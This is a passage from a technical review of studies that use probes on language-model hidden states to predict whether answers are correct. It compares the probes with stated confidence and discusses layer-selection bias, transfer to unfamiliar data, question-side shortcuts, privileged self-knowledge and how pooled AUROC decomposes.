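The middle layers usually give the best probes. In the 36-layer forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, AUROC was highest from about layer 19 to layer 24. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* tested every eighth layer and generally found the lowest ECE at layers 16 to 24.

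Probes at later layers are sometimes less well calibrated but discriminate about as well. For Qwen3-14B on factual questions, moving the probe from layer 16 to layer 32 barely changed AUROC (0.79 to 0.78) but raised ECE from 0.09 to 0.16. On logic questions, the same move raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.80 and ECE from 0.17 to 0.24.

In the forecasting model, the position at which a probe read the text made little difference to ranking. Probes that read only up to the start of the model's reasoning had an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the 0.756 of the researchers' chosen probe, which read to the end of the reasoning. An early probe gives the same score to all ten forecasts on a question because they share a prompt, so its AUROC must come entirely from distinguishing between questions.

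The forecasting probes combined hidden states from many positions in one of three ways, a step known as pooling. Mean pooling averages the hidden states h_i over all positions. Attention pooling takes a weighted average with weights

a_i = exp(q·h_i) / Σ exp(q·h_j),

where q is a vector that the probe learns, so a few positions can dominate. Covariance pooling converts each hidden state into two lists of 64 numbers, using learned weights. It multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages the 4,096 products over all positions. This captures which features of the hidden states tend to be large together. A linear layer then turns the pooled values into a score.

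In the forecasting model, covariance probes ranked answers about as well as the overconfident attention probes and were much better calibrated. This difference in calibration did not appear in GLM-4.5-Air, where an attention probe had an ECE of 0.102 and the best-calibrated probe of any kind had 0.097, so attention pooling does not always produce overconfident probes. The researchers did not recalibrate the probabilities, and Platt scaling might have removed much of the overconfidence without lowering AUROC.

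### Choosing the best layer on the test set

Choosing the best of many layers by test score inflates the reported result. Suppose probes at 20 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and the test set has 150 correct and 150 incorrect answers. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 20 measured values would be 0.756 on average.

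In practice the errors are not independent, because all the probes are tested on the same answers and neighboring layers have similar hidden states. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of 0.8, the highest measured AUROC averages 0.725. Verbal confidence with a true AUROC of 0.70, measured with one fixed prompt, has an average measured AUROC of 0.70. The probe therefore seems to lead by between 0.025 (with a correlation of 0.8) and 0.056 (with independent errors) when the two methods are equally good.

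Choosing the probe's layer by its score on the test answers biases that score upward. Verbal confidence would get the same boost if researchers tried 20 prompts and reported the best one, but most studies use a single prompt. Choosing the layer on separate validation data removes the bias, because any luck the chosen layer had on the validation answers doesn't carry over to the test answers.

The researchers chose the probe by its results on the test forecasts, so this problem could affect the main forecasting result, a near-tie in AUROC between the probe and the stated probabilities. If selection inflated the probe's score, the stated probabilities actually ranked the forecasts slightly better than the probe did.

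*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compared at most four layers for each model, chose the one with the lowest ECE on validation data, and then tested the probe from that layer once on other answers. Selection on the test set therefore can't explain why its probes beat stated confidence on both AUROC and ECE.

ECE is still a weak basis for choosing a layer. The validation sets had only about a hundred answers, and with ten bins a perfectly calibrated probe could have an ECE of around 0.1 from noise alone. Choosing by ECE can also favor a layer where the probe has learned little more than the base rate. Because near-chance probes have a low ECE, the forecasting study used the Brier score to show calibration across its sweep.

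### Before and after the model solves the problem

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also compared probes at two points. One probe read the end of a prompt that asked the model to estimate its chance of success without solving the problem. The other read the end of a prompt that came after the model had answered and asked for its confidence. The table gives AUROC averaged over five open models.

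| Subject | Probe before | Probe after | Stated before | Stated after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.756 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.722 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.668 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The probe and the model's stated confidence both improved once the model had answered. The probe's ECE on factual questions also fell, from 0.161 to 0.104. Measuring the two signals at different times can hide most of the gap between them. On factual questions, the probe outperformed stated confidence by roughly 0.1 when both were measured after the answer, but by only about 0.03 when the probe was measured before the answer and stated confidence after it.

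Answering first can improve how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers, and the gain can be far larger in a stronger model. On mathematics, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was 0.50 before the model answered the problems and 0.79 afterward. The study could not compare this stated confidence with a probe because the model's hidden states are not public.

To recover the benefit of answering without making the model answer, the study then trained a predictor on pre-answer hidden states, using the post-answer probe's probabilities as targets instead of 0/1 labels. The predictor's AUROC was 0.731 on factual questions, 0.696 on logic and 0.652 on mathematics, which closed between half and three-quarters of the gap.

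This predictor had access to the same hidden states as the ordinary pre-answer probe, so those states must have contained information that the ordinary probe missed. The predictor probably did better because its targets were less noisy. If the model had an 80% chance of solving a problem but happened to fail, a target near 0.8 is more informative than a label of 0. Some of the difference between early and late probes therefore comes from how hard it is to train the early one, rather than from anything the model computes while answering.

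The new predictor beat the ordinary pre-answer probe when both had only 25 training examples, so the study also describes the method as efficient with labels. But the predictor's targets came from a post-answer probe trained on the full set of about 1,000 labels, so a developer with only 25 labels couldn't reproduce the result.

### Ranking on unfamiliar questions

A probe can fail on new questions in two ways. Suppose every new hidden state differs from a familiar one by the same vector d. The probe's score before the sigmoid becomes

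w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d.

Every score moves by the same amount, which changes the probabilities but not AUROC. If w·d is 1, an output of 0.70 becomes 0.86. Refitting b on a few labeled answers would correct this. But if correct and incorrect answers now differ along another direction in the hidden states, w ranks them badly, and recalibration can't fix the ranking.

Stacey and colleagues found that probes often fail in the second way. They trained every probe on 1,800 examples and varied where the examples came from. The table gives PRR for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three short-answer test datasets. The first two probes are small neural networks like those Azaria and Mitchell used, and the next two are designs from 2025. The method in the last row uses the probability of the whole answer and needs no training.

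| Signal | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Medical questions only | Several summary datasets | Dialogue summaries only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle-layer hidden states | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Last-layer hidden states | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention patterns | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Distance from training answers | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
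| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe was slightly better than token probability on familiar questions and worse everywhere else. Using the middle layer instead of the last raised the score by 0.09 on familiar questions, 0.20 after training on nine other datasets, and 0.49 after training on several summary datasets. Neither newer design matched the middle-layer network on unfamiliar data. Most of these figures come from a single training run, and the negative ones probably indicate performance no better than chance. For example, the last-layer probe scored −0.33 on SciQ in one run after training on summaries, but averaged −0.02 over five runs.

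Averaging the hidden states over the answer, instead of reading only the last token, also helped more when the probe had been trained on summaries. Across six models, it raised the PRR from 0.08 to 0.20 after training on summaries, but only from 0.57 to 0.59 on familiar questions. More labels helped much less than a better layer. Quadrupling the training set for the middle-layer Llama probe raised its PRR after training on summaries from 0.30 to 0.32.

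On long answers, the middle-layer probe's PRR dropped from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on unfamiliar data. AlignScore's grading may explain some of these low values. When GPT-5 graded the test answers instead, PRR on unfamiliar data was somewhat higher, between 0.08 and 0.14.

Linear probes could still rank answers when the researchers trained and tested them within each dataset, so the hidden states still contained the information needed to do this. However, the relationship between hidden states and correctness had changed from one dataset to another.

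Srey and colleagues tested transfer between question formats as well as between datasets. For Qwen3-8B, a probe on the final hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.79 on a different dataset with the same format, such as another set of short-answer questions. With a different format, such as multiple choice instead of short answers, AUROC fell to 0.60. A probe that used just three numbers (two measures of how hidden states vary across layers, plus the entropy of the token probabilities) had an AUROC of 0.76 with the same format and 0.75 with a different one. Its in-distribution AUROC was lower than that of the hidden-state probes, so a developer choosing by that measure would have rejected it. The methods ranked substantially differently for Gemma 3 12B, so the three-number probe is not a safe default for every model.

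The researchers also had Qwen3-8B write passages about people, books, cities and other topics, then split the passages into individual claims. They trained probes on final hidden states using labeled claims from biographies. Increasing the number of labeled claims from 64 to 256 raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.78 on other biography claims from the same set, but only from 0.58 to 0.62 on average across eight other sets of claims. The entropy of the model's token probabilities, which requires no labels, reached 0.68 across those eight sets.

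Neither of these transfer studies tested verbal confidence, so although they weaken the case for using a trained probe everywhere, they don't show that verbal confidence would do better. Ordinary verbal confidence needs no labeled training set, so it can't fail by relying on a direction learned from the wrong questions. Its ranking can still get worse on new material, as when the forecasting model's AUROC fell to 0.587 on the Al Jazeera questions.

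### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

A probe can be poorly calibrated on new data even when it still ranks answers well, because it learns the base rate of its training answers. Only 33% of Qwen's claims in the training biographies were correct, compared with 89% of its claims about books. A probe that always predicted 33% would have an ECE of 0.56 on the book claims. Srey and colleagues report only ranking metrics for these claims, so the loss of calibration is unknown.

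Some of that change in base rate probably comes from the grader. The judge model had reference evidence for the training biographies but not for the other claims. It graded a second set of biographies without evidence and marked 67% of Qwen's claims correct. A probe's apparent failure on new topics can therefore come partly from a change in how strictly the answers were graded.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* measured calibration under a milder shift. With 500 labels, its ordinary pre-answer probes had an average ECE of 0.225 on the dataset they trained on and 0.306 on another dataset in the same subject. The test sets were also balanced, so their base rates differed less than base rates often do in practice. The study does not report AUROC for the transferred probes, so it is unclear whether recalibration alone would have fixed them.

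*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports both AUROC and ECE for a mathematics test. The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 problems from a standard dataset and tested them on 580 answers to problems from the AMC and the harder AIME competitions. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. The best alternatives used token probabilities and had an AUROC of 0.752 and, after recalibration, an ECE of 0.270.

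On these harder problems, the probe's AUROC was even higher for a version of Qwen trained to state its confidence, at 0.929 compared with 0.865 for token probability. But the probe's ECE was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.125 for recalibrated stated confidence, so its probabilities were no longer the best calibrated. Some of the probe's AUROC may come from telling the two competitions apart, because a probe can raise its AUROC just by giving lower scores to the AIME problems.

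These results are consistent with the failures Stacey and colleagues found, because moving to harder problems in the same subject is a smaller change than moving from summaries to trivia. Whether a probe generalizes depends on the size of the change, and can also depend on whether generalization is measured with AUROC or ECE.

### What to fix before the comparison

A fair comparison has to split the data by question before any training. The GLM probes in the forecasting study learned from three answers to each of 3,945 questions. If answers to one question end up in both the training and test data, a probe can do well by learning how often the model got that question right. Splitting by question prevents this, though a probe can still exploit wording typical of hard questions. Confidence intervals should also treat each question as a unit, because ten forecasts on one question provide less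 evidence than one forecast on each of ten questions.

The researchers should use validation questions to choose the probe's layer, position, pooling method and stopping point, preferably by log loss or Brier score, and use the test questions only once. They should choose the prompt for verbal confidence on the same validation questions. One grader should label the answers for both signals, and a human or a second grader should check a sample of the labels.

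The probe and verbal confidence should have access to the same labels. If the probe gets 1,000 labeled answers, the researchers should also use those answers to recalibrate verbal confidence or to fine-tune the model to state its confidence. On new kinds of questions, either both signals should get a few labels or neither should. A hundred or so new labels may be enough to recalibrate both, but the probe can also use them to learn a new direction in the hidden states. In the biography test of Srey and colleagues, 128 labels were enough for an AUROC of 0.72. If recalibrated verbal confidence ranks the same answers less well, the difference is a real advantage of access to the hidden states.

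## Predicting correctness without the model's own internal state

A probe can rank a model's answers well even if the hidden states contain nothing specific to that model. A hidden state at the end of a question reflects what the question is about, and some topics are harder than others. If a model usually gets questions about small villages wrong and questions about capital cities right, a probe can do well just by telling villages from capitals. A person who had seen the questions and a list of past results could do the same without access to the model.

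Researchers check whether predicting correctness requires the model's hidden states by training a second predictor on the same labels without them. This predictor may use the words of the question, an embedding from a small unrelated model, or the hidden states of another large model. If it ranks the answers as well as the probe does, the probe's AUROC is not evidence that the model has information about its own correctness.

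Two predictors with equal AUROCs may still use different information. For example, two scores with an AUROC of 0.75 each would reach about 0.83 together if they were independent and normally distributed. Adding the hidden states to the baseline and measuring the gain is more informative than comparing separate AUROCs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using a baseline that combined the information available from a model's output. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

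### Counting the words in the question

The simplest baseline, TF-IDF, turns a question into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. A word's number is higher if the word is frequent in that question and lower if it is common across all questions. A linear classifier fitted to these lists can learn which words tend to go with wrong answers, but it uses neither word order nor knowledge of the subject.

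Ghosh and colleagues compared this baseline with probes at 21 depths in their Qwen2.5 models. They defined the onset of the signal as the first of two consecutive depths at which a probe's AUROC was at least 0.65. For factual questions, 11 combinations of model and question set passed their checks. In 9 of these, the probe at the onset layer did no better than the word counts. The onset was usually in the first or second layer, where the probes' AUROC averaged 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the word counts.

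This finding applies only to the onset layer, and these probes predicted answer consistency, not correctness. Probes at deeper layers did better, with an average AUROC of 0.88 at the best depth for each combination. Some of their lead over the word counts comes from selection, because the researchers kept only combinations in which a probe at some depth beat the word counts, and each peak is the best of 21 results on at most 100 questions. The lead was larger on grade-school arithmetic, where the word counts had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.63 and the best probes 0.68 to 0.75.

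Probes that predict correctness can also outperform TF-IDF, a baseline built on word counts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used hidden states from before the answer to predict how often a model would solve each problem. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.64 with the success rates, compared with 0.25 to 0.47 for TF-IDF. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on Qwen3-1.7B still outperformed TF-IDF when the labels changed.

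### Shortcuts in the question

Word counts are a weak baseline because they can't recognize that two differently worded questions concern the same topic. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a better one. They first identified three ways a question can reveal whether its answer will count as correct:

- Some questions have several right answers, but the dataset lists only one. If it lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as wrong. A probe can learn which kinds of question have this defect.
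- Accuracy varies by domain. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy leaned toward 0% in some domains and 100% in others.
- A guess has a 50% chance of being right on a question with two options and almost none on an open question, so a probe can gain from recognizing the format.

Researchers can remove shortcuts they know about, but others may remain. Seo and colleagues therefore measured the total effect of such shortcuts by training a predictor on question embeddings from sBERT. They assumed that sBERT, with only 22.7 million parameters, is too small to store many facts, so its embeddings should reflect little more than a question's topic and format. They call this predictor's score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). Measured as AUROC, it was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

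ParaRel had the highest AQE, 0.83. A probe, a small neural network trained on Llama's hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.89 on ParaRel, so most of its performance above chance could be achieved from the question alone. When the researchers split ParaRel so that the test questions came from domains absent from the training data, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.70 and the AQE fell to 0.58.

Seo and colleagues subtract AQE from the probe's AUROC and treat the remainder as the contribution of the model's own information. On ParaRel, the remainder rose from 0.06 to 0.13 after the split, and they interpret this as greater use of that information. But a lower baseline leaves more room for improvement. The probe closed 35% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC before the split and 30% after it, so the rise could simply reflect the lower baseline.

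Token probability held up better across domains. When the researchers told Llama to answer in one word and used its highest probabilities for the first token, AUROC was 0.69 on the original ParaRel and 0.73 on the split version. This score, which has no access to the question's topic, did slightly better than the probe on unfamiliar domains.

### Shortcuts in the answers

The answers in a benchmark can also reveal the labels. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. In four of them, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. As a control, the researchers scored how similar the hallucinated answer's words were to the reference answer's. This score had an AUROC of 0.98 on one of the datasets, HaluEval. The score requires the reference answer, so it can't be used as a detector, only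 as a check on the dataset.

A high score for the text control doesn't prove that a particular probe relies on the same cues. A linear probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of only 0.54 on HaluEval, so it evidently didn't use them. Testing a probe on new answers provides more direct evidence. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, uses the differences between hidden states at several upper layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on the answers supplied with HaluEval and 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. The cues may not explain the whole drop, because a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than the false answers that ChatGPT wrote for the dataset.

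On HaluBench, which doesn't place the answers in the prompt this way, both probes had an AUROC of 0.91. *PARALLAX* reports the text control's AUROC as 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another, so it is unclear how much of the probes' performance the text could explain. If 0.77 is right, the text alone accounts for about two-thirds of their performance above chance.

### Familiar subjects and recalled facts

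Even without flaws in the dataset, a probe can predict correctness by detecting whether a subject is famous. A hidden state may reflect how often a name appeared in the training text, or whether the model is recalling something about it, without reflecting whether the answer is right.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated recall from correctness. They had Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model complete 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong completion, they blocked attention to the subject's name, so that later tokens could not take information directly from it, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

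They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct completions, such as completing the Obama prompt with "Chicago", a city strongly linked to Obama but not his birthplace. They called the other errors unassociated, as when a model gives "Portland" as the birthplace of someone it has no information about. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

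The table gives the AUROC for separating correct answers from each kind of error. The researchers trained separate probes for the two kinds.

| Predictor | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state at last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Hidden state at subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
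| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Page views involve no language model, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. The AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Since 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, page views alone would have an AUROC of about 0.81 on all of its answers.

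Page views and token probability were no better than chance on associated errors. The probes did better, so recall can't be the only relevant information in the hidden states. The test may also understate what a probe can do. The researchers selected associated errors because the subject had a large effect on the output, which is also typical of correct answers, so some of the similarity between the two groups comes from the selection.

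Associated errors matter most for well-known subjects, where they are more common. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most viewed subjects and 1% of those about the least viewed. A probe will therefore be less reliable for someone who asks mainly about famous subjects than it seemed in a test that mixed famous and obscure ones.

Probes that transfer between datasets may also be relying on how familiar the subject is to the model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of trivia questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted success on other knowledge datasets better than the models' stated confidence or predictors without access to hidden states did. The researchers take this as evidence of a deeper signal than the quirks of one dataset. The result is evidence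 against such quirks, but a familiarity signal would help on any set of factual questions.

### Another model as the predictor

A large language model is a much stronger outside predictor than a word count. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to predict their own correctness and that of other models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each predictor learned from about 10,000 labeled examples. Its prediction was the probability of the token "yes", so the study compared fine-tuned models, not probes. The table gives AUROC for two large models, with and without access to the answer.

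| Predictor | Qwen's correctness, question only | Llama's correctness, question only | Qwen's correctness, with answer | Llama's correctness, with answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

With access to the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did. Qwen got more of these questions right (83.5%, compared with Llama's 78.3%), and it could often spot a wrong answer because it would have answered correctly itself. Without the answers, the two models predicted Llama's correctness about equally well. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge about their own correctness.

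However, a difference in strength between predictors could hide a small amount of privileged knowledge. Without the answers, Qwen led Llama by 0.031 when predicting Qwen's correctness and by 0.006 when predicting Llama's. If Qwen were just the better predictor, the two leads should be about equal. The difference of 0.025 is what one would expect if each model had a slight advantage in predicting itself.

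The same calculation gives 0.018 and 0.010 for two pairs of smaller models. These differences are too small to rely on, since Qwen2.5 7B's score for predicting itself varied between 0.719 and 0.730 across two experiments. With the answers included, the calculation gives about −0.03 for both pairs the researchers tested, so there is no sign of a self-advantage.

They also compared five smaller models as predictors without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting the correctness of all five, including its own. After training on the combined results of eight models, it predicted Llama 3 70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). This comparison is uneven because Llama's P(True) wasn't trained on labels.

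Probes can also use the hidden states of outside models. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), linear probes on four observer models detected hallucinations in other models' answers with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. The test set was RAGTruth, where answers are supposed to be faithful to documents in the prompt. An observer can find such errors by comparing the answer with the documents, so a high AUROC on this task is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The probes' ECE was 0.073 to 0.088 on the full test set, where 34.9% of answers contained a hallucination, but reached 0.121 on individual tasks.

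The result conflicts with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's description of RAGTruth as unsolved for methods that use activations. In their tests, probes on Llama 3.3 70B performed near chance on it. They used only 500 RAGTruth examples, and a small training set may explain part of the difference.

Studies of other kinds of self-knowledge have had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to predict their own behavior did no better than other models trained on the same data. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models did no better than chance at judging the temperature setting used to generate their own text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), by contrast, found that models explained their own internal processes better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. None of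 these studies tested predictions of correctness.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons between models can miss privileged knowledge because models tend to get the same questions right. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three factual and two mathematical datasets. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

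Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and on 80% of the questions they are either both right or both wrong. They are then both right on 50% of the questions and both wrong on 30%. A score that records only whether the second model is right has an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting the first model's correctness. An external probe could therefore do well by detecting the second model's private information about its own success, which would hide any private information in the first model.

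To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the second model is right exactly when the first is wrong, so the score in the example would have an AUROC of 0.

The main probes were linear and used the hidden state at the last token of the question. Small neural networks gave similar results. On the full test sets, the self-probes were about as good as the best external probes, except that Gemma's self-probes were better by about 0.02 on the factual datasets. Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best for predicting the other models' correctness, so this advantage may only reflect Gemma's more informative representations.

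The self-probes led on the disagreements in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The researchers report that the self-probe closed about 5% of the gap between the external probe's AUROC and 1. When they added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as another source of external probes, the self-probes' lead for the original three models was 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers, and was no longer statistically significant in two of the nine combinations.

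These figures imply that the self-probes' AUROC on the disagreements was only about 0.50 to 0.57. Choosing the best layer increased the largest lead to 0.081, but the self-probe's AUROC was still about 0.56. Any private signal these probes detected would therefore help little in deciding which answers to trust when two models disagree.

### Why the probes train on all the questions

Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions and used the disagreements only for testing. If they had trained on the disagreements, an external probe could have learned to detect the second model's success and predict the opposite for the first model, without any information about the first model.

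The researchers consider the objection that disagreements often involve borderline questions, whose hidden states may differ in ways that happen to favor self-probes. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the external probes lost more.

External probes could also lose more for another reason. An external probe trained on all the questions learns that the first model is more likely to succeed when the second model does, which is true on most questions but false on every disagreement. The external probe could therefore fall below the self-probe even if the first model had no private information, and part of the 5% may come from this handicap.

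But the handicap also depends on privileged knowledge, because it can favor the self-probe only if the second model's hidden states contain information about that model's success that a probe can't get from the first model's hidden states. All three models served in both roles, and the self-probes led each time. The experiment therefore supports the existence of some privileged knowledge in factual recall, but it doesn't show how much any one model has. A useful further test would be to train a probe on an embedding model, which gives no answers of its own, and score it on the same disagreements.

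The pattern across layers is consistent with this reading. The self-probes had no lead in the early layers but gained one starting around layers 10 to 15, where other research places the recall of facts about a subject.

Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns. Probes on the model's hidden states for this sentence kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance AUROC on the factual datasets, so much of the signal comes from which subjects a question mentions. Because the hidden states came from the target model, this signal could still reflect the model's own familiarity with those subjects and may not be available without access to its internal state.

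In mathematics, the self-probes had no consistent lead even on the disagreements. External probes did better on GSM1K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions. This also weakens any conclusion drawn from the lead over word counts in Ghosh and colleagues' arithmetic tests, because another model's hidden states can reflect the structure of a problem, which word counts miss.

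The mathematical result applies only to predictions made before the model starts solving the problem. An error in the fourth line of a calculation can't affect the hidden state at the end of the question, so private information about such errors could still appear later.

### Difficulty for one model

These baselines treat difficulty as a confound, but knowing how hard a question is for one particular model is a kind of self-knowledge. A model that predicts it is likely to fail can search for the answer or decline to answer, even if most other models would fail too. The six-point difference in P(IK) that Kadavath and colleagues found between two models was early, weak evidence of model-specific self-knowledge.

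How hard people find a problem seems easier to predict from hidden states than whether the model will solve it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probes predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. As the open model GPT-OSS used more reasoning, the probes became worse at predicting its success but still predicted human difficulty well. A hidden state from before the reasoning may contain less information about the result when the model does more work afterward.

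*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of difficulty. It estimated confidence from a record of the model's own past attempts. The AUROC of this estimate was higher than that of stated confidence by 0.08 over all attempts and by 0.05 over pairs of attempts at equally difficult questions. The study attributes the remaining 0.05 to how hard a question is for that model. Its control for difficulty was coarse because it counted how many of three other models solved each question, which gives only four levels.

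Comparing answers to the same question fully controls for difficulty, including difficulty specific to one model. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they could still separate two answers to the same question. Even in such comparisons, a probe may track the model's own judgement of its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026) found this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* in cases where the two conflict.

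### The same baselines for verbal confidence

Verbal confidence can also reflect how well known a subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence ratings with each subject's fame and with whether the model had earlier answered the question correctly. Across all questions, confidence had a rank correlation of 0.305 with fame. Models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones, and this difference accounted for the whole correlation. Among obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame, and earlier correctness explained about 2% of the variance in confidence.

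Claude's confidence tracked fame and knowledge about equally, while the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama tracked fame more closely. An AUROC of 0.70 for verbal confidence is therefore no better evidence of self-knowledge than the same AUROC for a probe, unless it exceeds the AUROC achievable from the question alone.

A question-only baseline also helps explain why a probe outperforms verbal confidence. Suppose stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.70, a probe has 0.80, and a predictor trained on question embeddings with the same labels has 0.79. A developer would still do better with the probe than with stated confidence. But the probe's lead could come almost entirely from learning which questions the model tends to get wrong. Adding the question embeddings to stated confidence might close most of the gap without access to hidden states.

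## Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question

Question-only baselines can leave some differences in difficulty between questions uncontrolled. Researchers remove these differences by sampling several answers to each question and computing AUROC only from pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. By this measure, probes on the first few tokens of an answer are mostly close to chance, even when their AUROC pooled across questions is high. Probes on later tokens do better, but in the studies that compared them with scores computed from the model's output, those scores did about as well.

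### How pooled AUROC splits

Suppose question q has c_q correct answers and w_q incorrect ones, and all the questions together have C correct and W incorrect answers. Pooled AUROC is an average over C × W pairs. In Σ c_q w_q of these pairs, both answers are to the same question. Their share of all pairs is

λ = Σ c_q w_q / (C × W).

The average over all pairs is the average for same-question pairs and the average for different-question pairs, weighted by how common each kind is:

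pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, draws two consequences from this identity. If a score depends only on the question, all answers to the same question tie, so the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the model answers each question only once, no pair shares a question, so λ is 0 and pooled AUROC consists entirely of comparisons between questions.

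Sampling more answers to each question makes the within-question AUROC measurable, but it doesn't make λ large. With N questions and the same number of answers to each,

λ = (1/N) × (average of p_q(1 − p_q)) / (p(1 − p)),

where p_q is the model's accuracy on question q and p is its overall accuracy. The last fraction is never above 1, so λ is at most 1/N. In the forecasting test with ten forecasts on each of 302 questions, at most 0.33% of the pairs shared a question. That helps explain how probes that gave all ten forecasts on a question the same score could match the researchers' chosen probe.

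Pooled AUROC can still reflect information about individual answers when λ is small. A score that detects a slip in one answer also lowers that answer's rank against correct answers to other questions, which raises the between-question AUROC. But information about which questions are hard raises the between-question AUROC too, and pooled AUROC can't separate the two causes.

The within-question AUROC in the identity weights each question by its number of pairs. A question with five correct and five incorrect answers contributes 25 pairs, and one with nine correct and one incorrect contributes nine. Many studies instead take the unweighted average of the per-question AUROCs, which can give a somewhat different result. Under either weighting, questions that the model always or never gets right contribute nothing, so the result applies only to questions with mixed outcomes.

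### Two questions with ten answers each

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions. A model answers each question ten times, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A score assigns 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one.

There are ten correct and ten incorrect answers, which make 100 pairs:

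- In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question. All 18 are ties, worth 9 in total.
- In 81 pairs, the correct answer is to the easy question and the incorrect one is to the hard question. The correct answer wins all of these.
- In the last pair, the correct answer is to the hard question and loses.

The pooled AUROC is (9 + 81)/100, or 0.9. The within-question AUROC is 0.5, λ is 0.18, and the between-question AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988.

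Replacing the scores 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1 leaves every AUROC unchanged and makes calibration perfect. 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct, as are 10% of those scored 0.1, so ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a constant 0.5, because resolution also improves when a score separates the two questions. All three metrics look excellent even though the score doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Using it to choose among the ten answers to the hard question would find the correct one 10% of the time, the same as picking at random.

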